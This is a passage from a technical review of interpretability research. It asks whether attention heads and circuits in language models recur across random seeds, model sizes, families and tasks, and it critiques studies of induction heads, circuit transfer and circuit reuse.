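Elsewhere in the same study, the average CKA in deep layers is 0.917, far above the 0.274 figure. The two averages may cover different layers, but the difference needs an explanation before anyone relies on a sharp break at the point of decision.

The comparison with behaviour is more informative because it shows how similarity changes within one group of models. CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). It was also higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). CKA was therefore not measuring a shared way of reaching the answer.

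Mathematics was the exception, with a score of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so the models that succeed have to work alike. The small networks trained on modular addition give this some support, since most of the apparent differences between them were variations on one abstract procedure. But Usama and Chang came up with the explanation after seeing the result, and they say it needs independent validation.

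## Whether circuits recur across seeds, sizes and architectures

Similar activations in two models don't show that a circuit found in one also exists in the other, so researchers have to look for the circuit or at least its parts. Simple kinds of attention head appear in most of the language models they have checked, but there is less evidence about whole circuits. When one group tried to predict a model's circuits from those of a smaller, related model, the predictions matched the results of a direct search of the larger model mainly where that search had done badly.

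### The same design with a new seed

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small language models to see whether retraining produces the same attention heads. Twenty-four of their 26 configurations have two, four or eight layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, and they trained each of these 50 times from different seeds. The other two are GPT-2 small with two different optimizers, each trained five times.

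For every head, they recorded how it divided its attention on 100 prompts. On a single prompt this gives a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each position the head could attend to. They compared these tables by cosine similarity, picked the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, and averaged over all the other copies:

S(h) = averageₙ [ max_g averageₚ cos(A_h(p), A_g(p)) ]

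Here n runs over the other copies, g over the heads in the same layer of copy n, and p over the prompts. A head scores 1 if every other copy has a head in that layer that attends in exactly the same way.

In the design with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in other deep designs also matched well in the first and last layers and worst around the middle. The gap between the best and worst layers was larger in deeper models. Letting a head match a head in any layer of the other copy raised the scores only slightly, though the best match for a middle-layer head was quite often in a neighbouring layer.

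It is hard to tell how bad 0.70 is, because a head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones, so any two of these tables overlap somewhat, especially on short prompts. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, and another attends only to the previous token (or to itself, at the first token). Their similarity is √(H/n), where n is the number of tokens and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That comes to 0.68 on five tokens and 0.30 on fifty, even though neither head's rule changes. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from 5 tokens to 50. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall is probably due to the effect of prompt length on the similarity score.

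A second problem is that, by their own findings, heads in the early and late layers of a single model tend to resemble each other, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head with several near-copies in its own layer is easier to match in another seed than a distinctive head is. The high scores in the early and late layers may therefore reflect repetition within a layer as much as agreement between seeds. Gurnee and colleagues handled a similar problem with neurons by subtracting the best match expected by chance, and the same correction would help here.

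The score also doesn't measure what a head does with the tokens it attends to. Bali and colleagues did test whether heads matter, by setting each head's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, and the researchers suggest that the most critical parts of a model may be the hardest to find again. If so, circuits would be harder to reuse. But the correlations were small and noisy, and each is based on very few points because a layer has only 8 to 16 heads.

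A head decides where to attend by comparing a query, computed from the current position, with a key computed from each position it can see. Layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads in 25 of the 26 configurations, although in the eight with two layers the correlation could only be 1 or −1. The researchers therefore tried an optimizer with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In their most practical result, heads became clearly more stable in GPT-2 small, in the eight-layer models and in every design without MLPs, while the models' predictions stayed about as good as before. The gain was small in shallow models with MLPs.

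As with Huang and Rajan's recurrent networks, an account could therefore cover more models after a change in training, without anyone having improved it.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads that write to it. That would make sense, since different sets of heads could add up to the same total. But they scored the residual stream with CKA and the heads by comparing attention tables, so the two sets of scores are on different scales. CKA can also be high even between untrained models.

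None of this settles whether a retrained GPT-2 small would have Name Movers. Bali and colleagues retrained it ten times, but they compared heads on general text rather than on sentences about Mary and John. They also matched heads one at a time without checking how those heads connect, so two seeds with similar heads could still have different circuits.

### Heads with a known job

Other researchers choose a function and look for the heads that perform it. The simplest case is Trott's study of previous-token heads, which formed at about the same time in nearly every seed, but not always in the same layer. He measured the strongest such head in each of his 36 models at 16 points in training, and a single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variation. The curves for models of the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different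 sizes averaged 0.95.

These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because every curve starts near zero and rises steeply once. The checkpoints around the rise are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so two seeds that match to the nearest checkpoint could differ in timing by almost a factor of two. The agreement is still real, since 36 training runs didn't have to learn the same thing within such a narrow stretch of training.

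Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help a model choose between the meanings of a word. "Lamb", for example, is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb", so they searched for heads that attend from "lamb" to the adjective. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the strongest such head developed mostly between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. It was in layer 3 in roughly half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

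Trott found the same split between layers 3 and 4 for previous-token heads in the same nine seeds. This is not a second, independent result, because the adjective always comes just before the noun in these sentences, so a head that only attends to the previous token would look like a head that resolves meanings. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the standard copy of Pythia-14M by changing the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the model's two candidate heads kept attending to "friendly", but the other, which had scored highest in the original test, switched mainly to "of".

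They also disabled the two candidate heads in the standard copy. This made the distances between its representations of a word in different sentences a worse predictor of how closely related people judged the word's meanings to be. Disabling two other heads in the same layer had a smaller effect. They did not repeat these ablations in the other seeds, so the evidence that the layer 4 heads do the same job is that those heads attend to the same word and appear at the same time.

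### Induction heads and in-context learning

The evidence for recurrence across sizes is best for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. At every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short period visible as a bump in the training loss. In the same period, the models gained most of their in-context learning ability, which is the ability to use the text so far to predict what comes next.

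They measured this ability by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th. For example, a model with a loss of 2.8 at the 50th token and 2.4 at the 500th scores −0.4, which means it typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Induction heads form at about the same time as a jump in in-context learning, but the timing alone would be weak evidence because many things change early in training. The researchers therefore altered the architecture to change whether and when induction heads could form, and the jump shifted accordingly. In small models, ablating induction heads also greatly reduced in-context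 learning.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, they argue that the measurements change smoothly with size, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same. They call the whole case circumstantial.

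Models across a wide range of sizes contain heads that pass the induction test, but the causal evidence that these heads do most of a model's in-context learning comes from small models. Anyone counting the models an explanation covers would have to count these two claims separately, or the second could be credited with models that support only the first.

Researchers now dispute the second claim. Trott describes a debate about how directly induction heads contribute to in-context learning, citing Yin and Steinhardt (2025) among others. The disagreement may arise partly because people use "in-context learning" for different abilities. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean the general fall in loss over a passage, while many others mean learning a task, such as translation, from a few examples in the prompt. A head that continues repeated phrases should help a lot with the first but might help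 much less with the second.

### Circuits in larger models

Trott found that previous-token heads form slightly earlier in the larger Pythia models, develop faster and end up attending more strongly to the previous token. He also found more agreement in timing when both models in a pair were large. This fits the idea that bigger models become more alike, but his largest model has only 410 million parameters.

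Rivière and Trott's comparison of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M shows how much a finding that a mechanism recurs depends on the test. Both models have heads that attend to the word that determines a noun's meaning. In the larger model, several of these heads kept doing so when the phrase changed to "sort of", or when the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". In the smaller model, a separate set of heads handled verbs. If attention is the test, the larger model has better examples of the same mechanism.

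The match is much worse when judged by ablation. Disabling the two heads in Pythia-14M did about 30 times as much damage as disabling the best six in Pythia-410M. In the larger model, the effect had disappeared by the final layers, where ablating the chosen heads was no worse than ablating others. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function, since it has 384 of them and the smaller one has 24. The claim that some heads attend to the disambiguating word covers both models. The further claim that the model gets worse at the task without those heads fits the small model well but barely fits the large one.

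Tigges and colleagues studied whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). According to Trott's summary, they traced several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models and found that the circuits developed fairly similarly in models of different sizes. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say the study found that similar algorithms recur across sizes and stages of training, although the particular components vary.

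That is close to weak universality. A researcher who knows the algorithm in one Pythia model has a good idea of what to look for in the next, but still has to find the heads that implement it.

According to Trott's survey of earlier work, several specialized circuits start to form between two and ten billion tokens into training, whereas the Pythia models train on about 300 billion. If the same holds for other designs, researchers could study how a circuit forms without a full training run.

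### Other families of model

Models from different developers usually differ in training text, tokenizer and architecture all at once, so if their circuits differ, it is hard to tell why.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. Each test disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. For factual recall, which used prompts such as "The capital of France is", the figures below cover facts that every model in the family recalls correctly.

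| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh gives both figures for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model. Whichever figure is used, the Qwen models broke after far fewer ablations than the Pythia models, and size made much less difference than family. Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to grouped-query attention. In the Pythia models, every head has its own keys and its own values, the information it copies. In the Qwen models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a single ablation can disrupt all of them.

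This sharing also makes the comparison unfair. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets, so disabling one set affects six heads. If every ablation works that way, the six ablations needed for the induction task could disable as many as 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference on that task might then come entirely from how Venkatesh counted. The counting method would not so easily explain the difference on factual recall, where one ablation had the same effect as 50.

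In the two larger Qwen models, the head whose ablation did the most damage was in the first layer for both the indirect-object task and factual recall. This is another reason to doubt that these figures locate a circuit for each task, because the model may need that head to process any text at all. Venkatesh found that ablating comparison heads in other layers caused no such damage, but that does not rule out a head that every task depends on. Testing the same ablation on ordinary text would help show whether this is such a head.

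A circuit's position also seems to vary widely between models in the same family. For the indirect-object task, the most important head was in the last of 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B but in the first layer of the two larger Qwen models. In the Pythia models, it was between half and two thirds of the way through the layers. An explanation that gives even a rough position for this head would cover the Pythia models but not all the Qwen ones.

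Some of the models were weak at the task to begin with. In Pythia-160M, the two names' logits differed by 0.29, which makes the right name about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, on Wang and colleagues' sentences, the right name was about 35 times as probable. A model with a preference as slight as Pythia-160M's may not have the circuit at all, and breaking that preference would show little about how other models do the task.

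Pythia-160M also fits poorly with the claim that induction heads appear in every transformer with more than one layer. On random tokens with one repeated pair, it predicted the right token much worse than chance, and disabling 20 heads made no real difference. Yet its best head seems to have placed about two thirds of its attention where an induction head would. The model would therefore count as having an induction head only if heads are matched by attention rather than by function on this test. Olsson and colleagues repeated whole sequences instead of a single pair, which may be easier for a small model to recognize.

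Venkatesh acknowledges that the Qwen and Pythia families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as attention. The Qwen models were also given factual questions, while the Pythia models were given sentences to complete. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require two models trained identically, one with it and one without.

The largest architectural difference anyone has tried to bridge is between transformers and models without attention heads. Shao and colleagues cite *Towards Universality* (2024) as evidence that similar mechanisms exist in transformers and in Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. Any explanation that covers both has to describe what the parts do without calling them heads. A list of Name Movers and Induction Heads could not apply to Mamba even if Mamba followed exactly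 the same steps.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls the results on circuit universality mixed. As evidence for universality, it cites induction heads, duplicate-token heads and successor heads, each of which has been found in several language models. Successor heads map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. As evidence against universality, it cites the Clock and the Pizza, two different algorithms that neural networks can learn for modular addition. The favourable evidence is therefore mostly about single kinds of head, and the best-known counterexample isn't about language.

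### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

If circuits recur, a circuit found with little compute in a small model should help locate the corresponding one in a larger model. Shao and colleagues tested this with a method called Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment.

They start with a score for how much each attention head and MLP in the small model matters to a task. A fast approximation to ablation supplies these scores, which form a list s. The method then learns a table of weights W that converts them into predicted scores for the parts of the large model:

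ŝ = sW

For Llama-3 models with one billion and three billion parameters, s has 528 entries and ŝ has 700. The method squeezes each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, which sets how far that part of the large model keeps its normal activation:

A_mixed = m A_normal + (1 − m) A_corrupted

The corrupted activation comes from a prompt of the same form with the important information changed. If W has picked out the right parts, the large model should still give its normal answer despite the corruption elsewhere. Training therefore adjusts W to minimize

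KL(P_normal ‖ P_mixed) + λ · average(m)

The first term measures how far the mixed run's output probabilities are from the normal ones. The second penalizes keeping too many parts, since keeping all of them would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining anything. The method never requires a known circuit in the large model.

In the hardest test, the researchers predicted the circuit for a task left out of W's training. For multiple-choice questions, for instance, they trained W only on the other tasks, then applied it to the small model's scores for multiple choice. They used the six tasks in the MIB benchmark and its CPR measure, which averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes. An untrained, random W scored 0.25. A ranking would score exactly 0.25 if faithfulness stayed at 0 for circuits up to half the model's size, then rose in a straight line to 1 for the full model, which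 may be why 0.25 appears so often in their results.

The table gives averages over tasks for the strongest scoring method. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of a fresh search's advantage over a random mapping the transferred circuits kept.

| Small model → large model | Fresh search | Transferred circuit | Random mapping | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 146% |
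| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 8% |

Shao and colleagues report higher figures because they divide the transferred score by the fresh score without subtracting the random score. By that method, their best transfer on multiple choice from the smallest Qwen model to the next smallest recovers 28%, but a random mapping would recover 23%.

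In the first row, the transferred circuits beat those from a direct search of the large model overall. Shao and colleagues suggest that smaller models give cleaner signals. But the direct search hardly worked on three of the six tasks, scoring 0.28 on the indirect-object task, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction. It did better on the easy and hard science questions, where it also beat the transferred circuits. In the 8B model and the larger Qwen models, the direct search was much stronger, and transfer fell well short of it.

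Even so, the Llama results are evidence that something carries over from the small model to the large one. When the researchers shuffled the small model's scores before applying W, most of the advantage over a random mapping disappeared on four of the tasks where that advantage had been large. The exception was the easy science questions, where the score fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so W had probably learned which parts of the large model are useful in general. Matching layers by relative depth, with no training, scored 0.25 on every task, so knowing roughly how far through the small model a circuit sits did not help to find it in the large one.

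Adding a layer to make the mapping more flexible raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks it had trained on but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on tasks it hadn't. That is what we would expect if the extra layer let the mapping memorize circuits for particular tasks. The simpler mapping has to find a correspondence between parts that holds across several tasks, which is closer to what an advocate of breadth wants.

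The method predicts which parts of the large model matter, but a full mechanistic account would also need to predict what they do and how they connect. Every pair of models tested comes from one family. Training W requires running the large model many times, so the method saves computation only if people reuse W for further tasks.

Transfer also failed for the indirect-object circuit, the field's standard example. Transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium scored 0.25, no better than a random mapping, while a fresh search scored 1.42. Training W on the indirect-object task did not help, with a score of 0.22. The failure may come from a weakness in the mapping, because Sun and Toneva's method had rated the GPT-2 models as fairly similar on this task. But the circuits may also differ. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads acting on the output attended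 to neither name.

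## Whether one circuit covers a whole task, or several tasks

Counting the tasks a circuit explains requires deciding which sentences belong to each task. For the indirect-object task, everyone would include "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but it is less obvious whether to include a version with three names or one about Person X and Person Y. In practice, circuit researchers define a task by the dataset they write for it.

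The usual search methods cannot correct a bad choice of dataset, because they return one circuit per dataset. They score how much each connection matters on every prompt, average the scores and keep the highest. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives an example of what averaging can hide. The researchers mixed addition prompts with entity-binding prompts. An entity-binding prompt states which object is in which box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The researchers searched Llama-3.1 8B for circuits containing 5% of its connections.

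| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

About 70% of the connections in the mixture's circuit appeared in only one of the two separate circuits, so it was largely two circuits joined. Measuring its faithfulness did not reveal this, and it would still count as covering two tasks. The effect is common but not universal. With a cruder search method, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

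### Swapping circuits between versions of a task

If a dataset can hide two tasks, a single task might also hide several mechanisms. To find out, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Seven were indirect-object variants, 17 were about entity binding, five were about addition, and three asked the model to continue a repeated sequence of names. The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the kind of label, but not how the answer depends on the question. The researchers found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then swapped circuits between variants that differed in one respect and calculated

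shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j, and Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the circuits found on variants i and j. The shortfall is how much less faithful Cᵢ is than Cⱼ on the prompts in Dⱼ.

With only 200 test prompts, chance alone could produce a small shortfall, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant. They resampled the variant's test prompts twice, scored its own circuit on both samples and recorded the difference between the scores. They did this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

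In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit found on sentences about Person X and Person Y scored 0.83 on those sentences, while the circuit found on sentences with ordinary names scored 0.56 on them. The shortfall of 0.27 was far above the floor of 0.04. The Person X and Person Y circuit also failed on sentences with ordinary names, with a shortfall of 0.13.

The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

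| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer can occur when one circuit does everything the other does and more. In Llama, the circuit found on sentences with three names scored 0.98 on sentences with two. The circuit found on two-name sentences scored 0.90 on those sentences and only 0.57 on sentences with three names.

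Circuits can share many connections and still fail to transfer. In the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions, the overlap between the two circuits' connections ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. At 0.48, two circuits of 100 connections share about 65. Random circuits of this size would overlap by 0.026, while circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58. Overlap counts every connection equally, but a model's answer may depend heavily on a few of them. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, so overlap did not distinguish these two groups.

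"Fail" is sometimes too strong a word. The circuit found in Qwen on questions about the last of eight boxes scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth. This counts as a failure because the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98.

A more serious problem is that a variant's own circuit is not always the best one available for it. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.89 on sentences with an added clause, while the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.56. The subject-first circuit also scored 0.77 on the version with Person X and Person Y, which reduces the shortfall there from 0.27 to 0.06. Part of this apparent failure may come from name order instead of the switch to letters, because the ordinary-name dataset mixes both orders and the published example of the lettered version has the subject first. The noise floor does not cover such problems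 because it accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit.

### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. An attention head decides how strongly to attend from position d to position s with a score of the form

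x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. Each vector is a sum of what earlier parts of the model wrote there. Franco and colleagues split each part's contribution along the directions to which Ω responds, then remove the most influential pieces until the head stops attending to s. They call the removed pieces signals, and trace each one back to the part that wrote it.

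Researchers found circuits for indirect-object sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, then grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order. Pythia-160M's fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording. Counting tasks by groups of similar circuits would therefore give a different number for each model from the same sentences.

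Head 9.9, one of the original Name Movers, is in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark Kelly with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", which head 9.9 uses to find her name. When the indirect object comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong name, and the head relies instead on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted significantly better than chance, so the details are only suggestive.

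A multilingual model showed a similar pattern. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by name order and then by language. Earlier work had found that models use many of the same parts for an indirect-object sentence and its translation. Franco and colleagues confirmed this but found that the signals between those parts often depended on the language. An explanation that names heads could cover all four languages, but one that also describes signals might need a version for each.

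### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits may also differ because of the search that found them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. Running the search three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

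In Pythia-1.4B, most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search on new prompts. Those circuits had an average overlap of 0.37, and two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found only for one band helped that band more than the other conditions. They started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found only for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions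 alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

The researchers conclude that the model has several routes for the same information, and that the search keeps some and discards others almost arbitrarily. On this view, a list of connections describes the mechanism in too much detail. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models was consistent with the main result.

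Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They replaced the model's activations at the final position with those from a prompt in another band, and the four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But that figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swap may show only that the answer has the same form in both bands, not that the model computed it in the same way.

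These results are compatible with the failed swaps between variants, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were, while the variants differed in, for example, the number of names or which box the question was about. The task most like their copying task is continuing repeated sequences, where circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs. Both studies give reasons to distrust overlap between circuits and to test them by swapping instead.

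They differ more in how they interpret one-way transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The variant test would probably count this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits and do not propose a second mechanism. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore poor evidence that tasks contain several mechanisms. The remaining evidence is the seven pairs that failed in both directions, and adding each variant's own connections to a shared core would be a useful test of those.

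One-way failures still limit a circuit's breadth. A circuit that works on sentences with two names but fails on those with three does not cover the three-name sentences, even if the model handles both kinds with one mechanism.

### Heads shared between two tasks

An explanation might also cover more than one task because the model reuses its parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task with questions about coloured objects. In the colour task, the model sees one worked example, then reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did badly on the colour questions.

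They first repeated Wang and colleagues' analysis in the larger model and found all the same kinds of head. This makes it more likely that the attempt to predict GPT-2 medium's circuit from GPT-2 small's failed because of the prediction method. One notable difference was that GPT-2 medium's Negative Name Mover attends only to the repeated name, so it helps the model by making the wrong answer less likely.

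Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task and found that 25 of the 32 heads (78%) were in both circuits. Four were only in the indirect-object circuit and three only in the colour circuit. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer to the output. The main difference is in how the model directs the copying heads. For names, the S-Inhibition Heads signal which name to avoid. For colours, three other heads pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked the model's final position from reading the question, accuracy on the colour task fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

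GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours but was right on only 49.6% of the colour questions. The three S-Inhibition Heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the Negative Name Mover to attend to the two wrong colours, as they would to the wrong name in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

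The rise in accuracy is less surprising because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Redirecting only the Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, raised accuracy to 78.1%. The change in the copying heads is better evidence of reuse. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as we would expect from the indirect-object circuit.

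The 78% figure also depends on treating whole heads as the parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a shared core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when they kept all the outputs of every part in it, instead of only the selected connections. Two tasks can therefore share heads while using different connections between them. But Merullo and colleagues say that the circuit for choosing a later year in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly warns against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting.

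### Two code models and two programming languages

Programming languages provide a more principled list of things to count, because a grammar defines their constructs in advance. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) studied 58 constructs and built-in terms in Python and 57 in Rust, using Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Because the study uses two languages and two models, it can separate differences between languages from differences between models.

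For a Python `for` loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that contain a loop but otherwise vary, and found the set A of neurons active on all of them. A second set, B, contains the neurons active on every prompt where the word "for" appears without a loop, as in a comment. The proportion of neurons specific to the construct is

|A \ B| / |A|

If 400 neurons respond to every loop and 300 of them also respond to every stray "for", the proportion is 0.25.

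The constructs ranked roughly similarly by this proportion in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the proportion peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The average proportion was two to three times as high for Rust as for Python in both models, which Wilam attributes to Rust's stricter syntax making its keywords less ambiguous.

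Wilam concludes that the constructs that get dedicated neurons depend on the task, while where and how the model processes them depends on the model. The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. The sets contain neurons without their connections, so they are not circuits in the sense used elsewhere in this report. The claim about the task rests only on rough agreement between two models. Wilam also used the same fixed activation threshold for both models, so part of the difference in layers could come from a difference in the typical size of their activations.

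Only Qwen's Python neurons had a causal test. Removing the neurons specific to a construct clearly had the predicted effect for four constructs and marginally did for two. For `break`, removing the same number of random neurons had a larger effect than removing the neurons specific to it.

We also can't tell from a grammar how many tasks there are across languages. Python defines functions with `def` and Rust with `fn`, and Wilam treated the two as equivalent. The neurons for these keywords overlapped by 15% on average in DeepSeek but by only 4% in Qwen, below Wilam's 10% threshold. By that test, defining a function is one task in DeepSeek and two in Qwen.

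### Counting tasks or counting inputs

A few tasks have a complete list of possible inputs. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769, so an explanation can be checked on all of them. Most tasks given to language models have no such list, so researchers choose some prompts and test the circuit on those.

The number of tasks then depends partly on how finely researchers divide them. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs of variants because the researchers wrote 17 versions of it, eight of which differ only in which box the question is about. Circuits transferred both ways in 28% of those pairs and in 43% of the pairs from the other three tasks. If the researchers had written fewer questions about boxes, the overall figure of 32% would have been different, even with the same models.

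An alternative is to group prompts by which of the model's connections matter for each one, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* does. The method separated different tasks perfectly, and it separated most of the prompts in the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. The method also did not reliably choose the number of groups. It divided a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small into seven groups, and within single tasks the researchers set the number themselves because the automatic choice was too high.

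For most language tasks, then, researchers can count only the sets of inputs on which an account passes, and that number means little without a description of how the sets differ. Wang and colleagues tested their account on sentences from 15 templates with ordinary names. Those tests don't show whether it also covers sentences with three names, or with Person X and Person Y, even if all of these are called "the indirect-object task."

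## How a count of models could be scored, and what it would miss

Suppose researchers agreed on one set of prompts for the indirect-object task and wanted to rank rival accounts of it by breadth. The simplest score sets a faithfulness threshold t and counts the models on which an account reaches it:

B(t) = number of models m with f(m) ≥ t

Here f(m) is the account's faithfulness on model m. In an invented example, account A scores 0.60 on each of 12 models from two families, account B scores 0.95 on one model, and account C scores 0.85 on each of three models from three families.

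| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models at 0.5 or above | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Models at 0.8 or above | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Families at 0.5 or above | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of faithfulness over all models | 7.2 | 0.95 | 2.55 |

A ranks first at a threshold of 0.5 and last at 0.8, although the accounts and the models are the same. B ranks first only at a threshold above 0.85, with a count of one.

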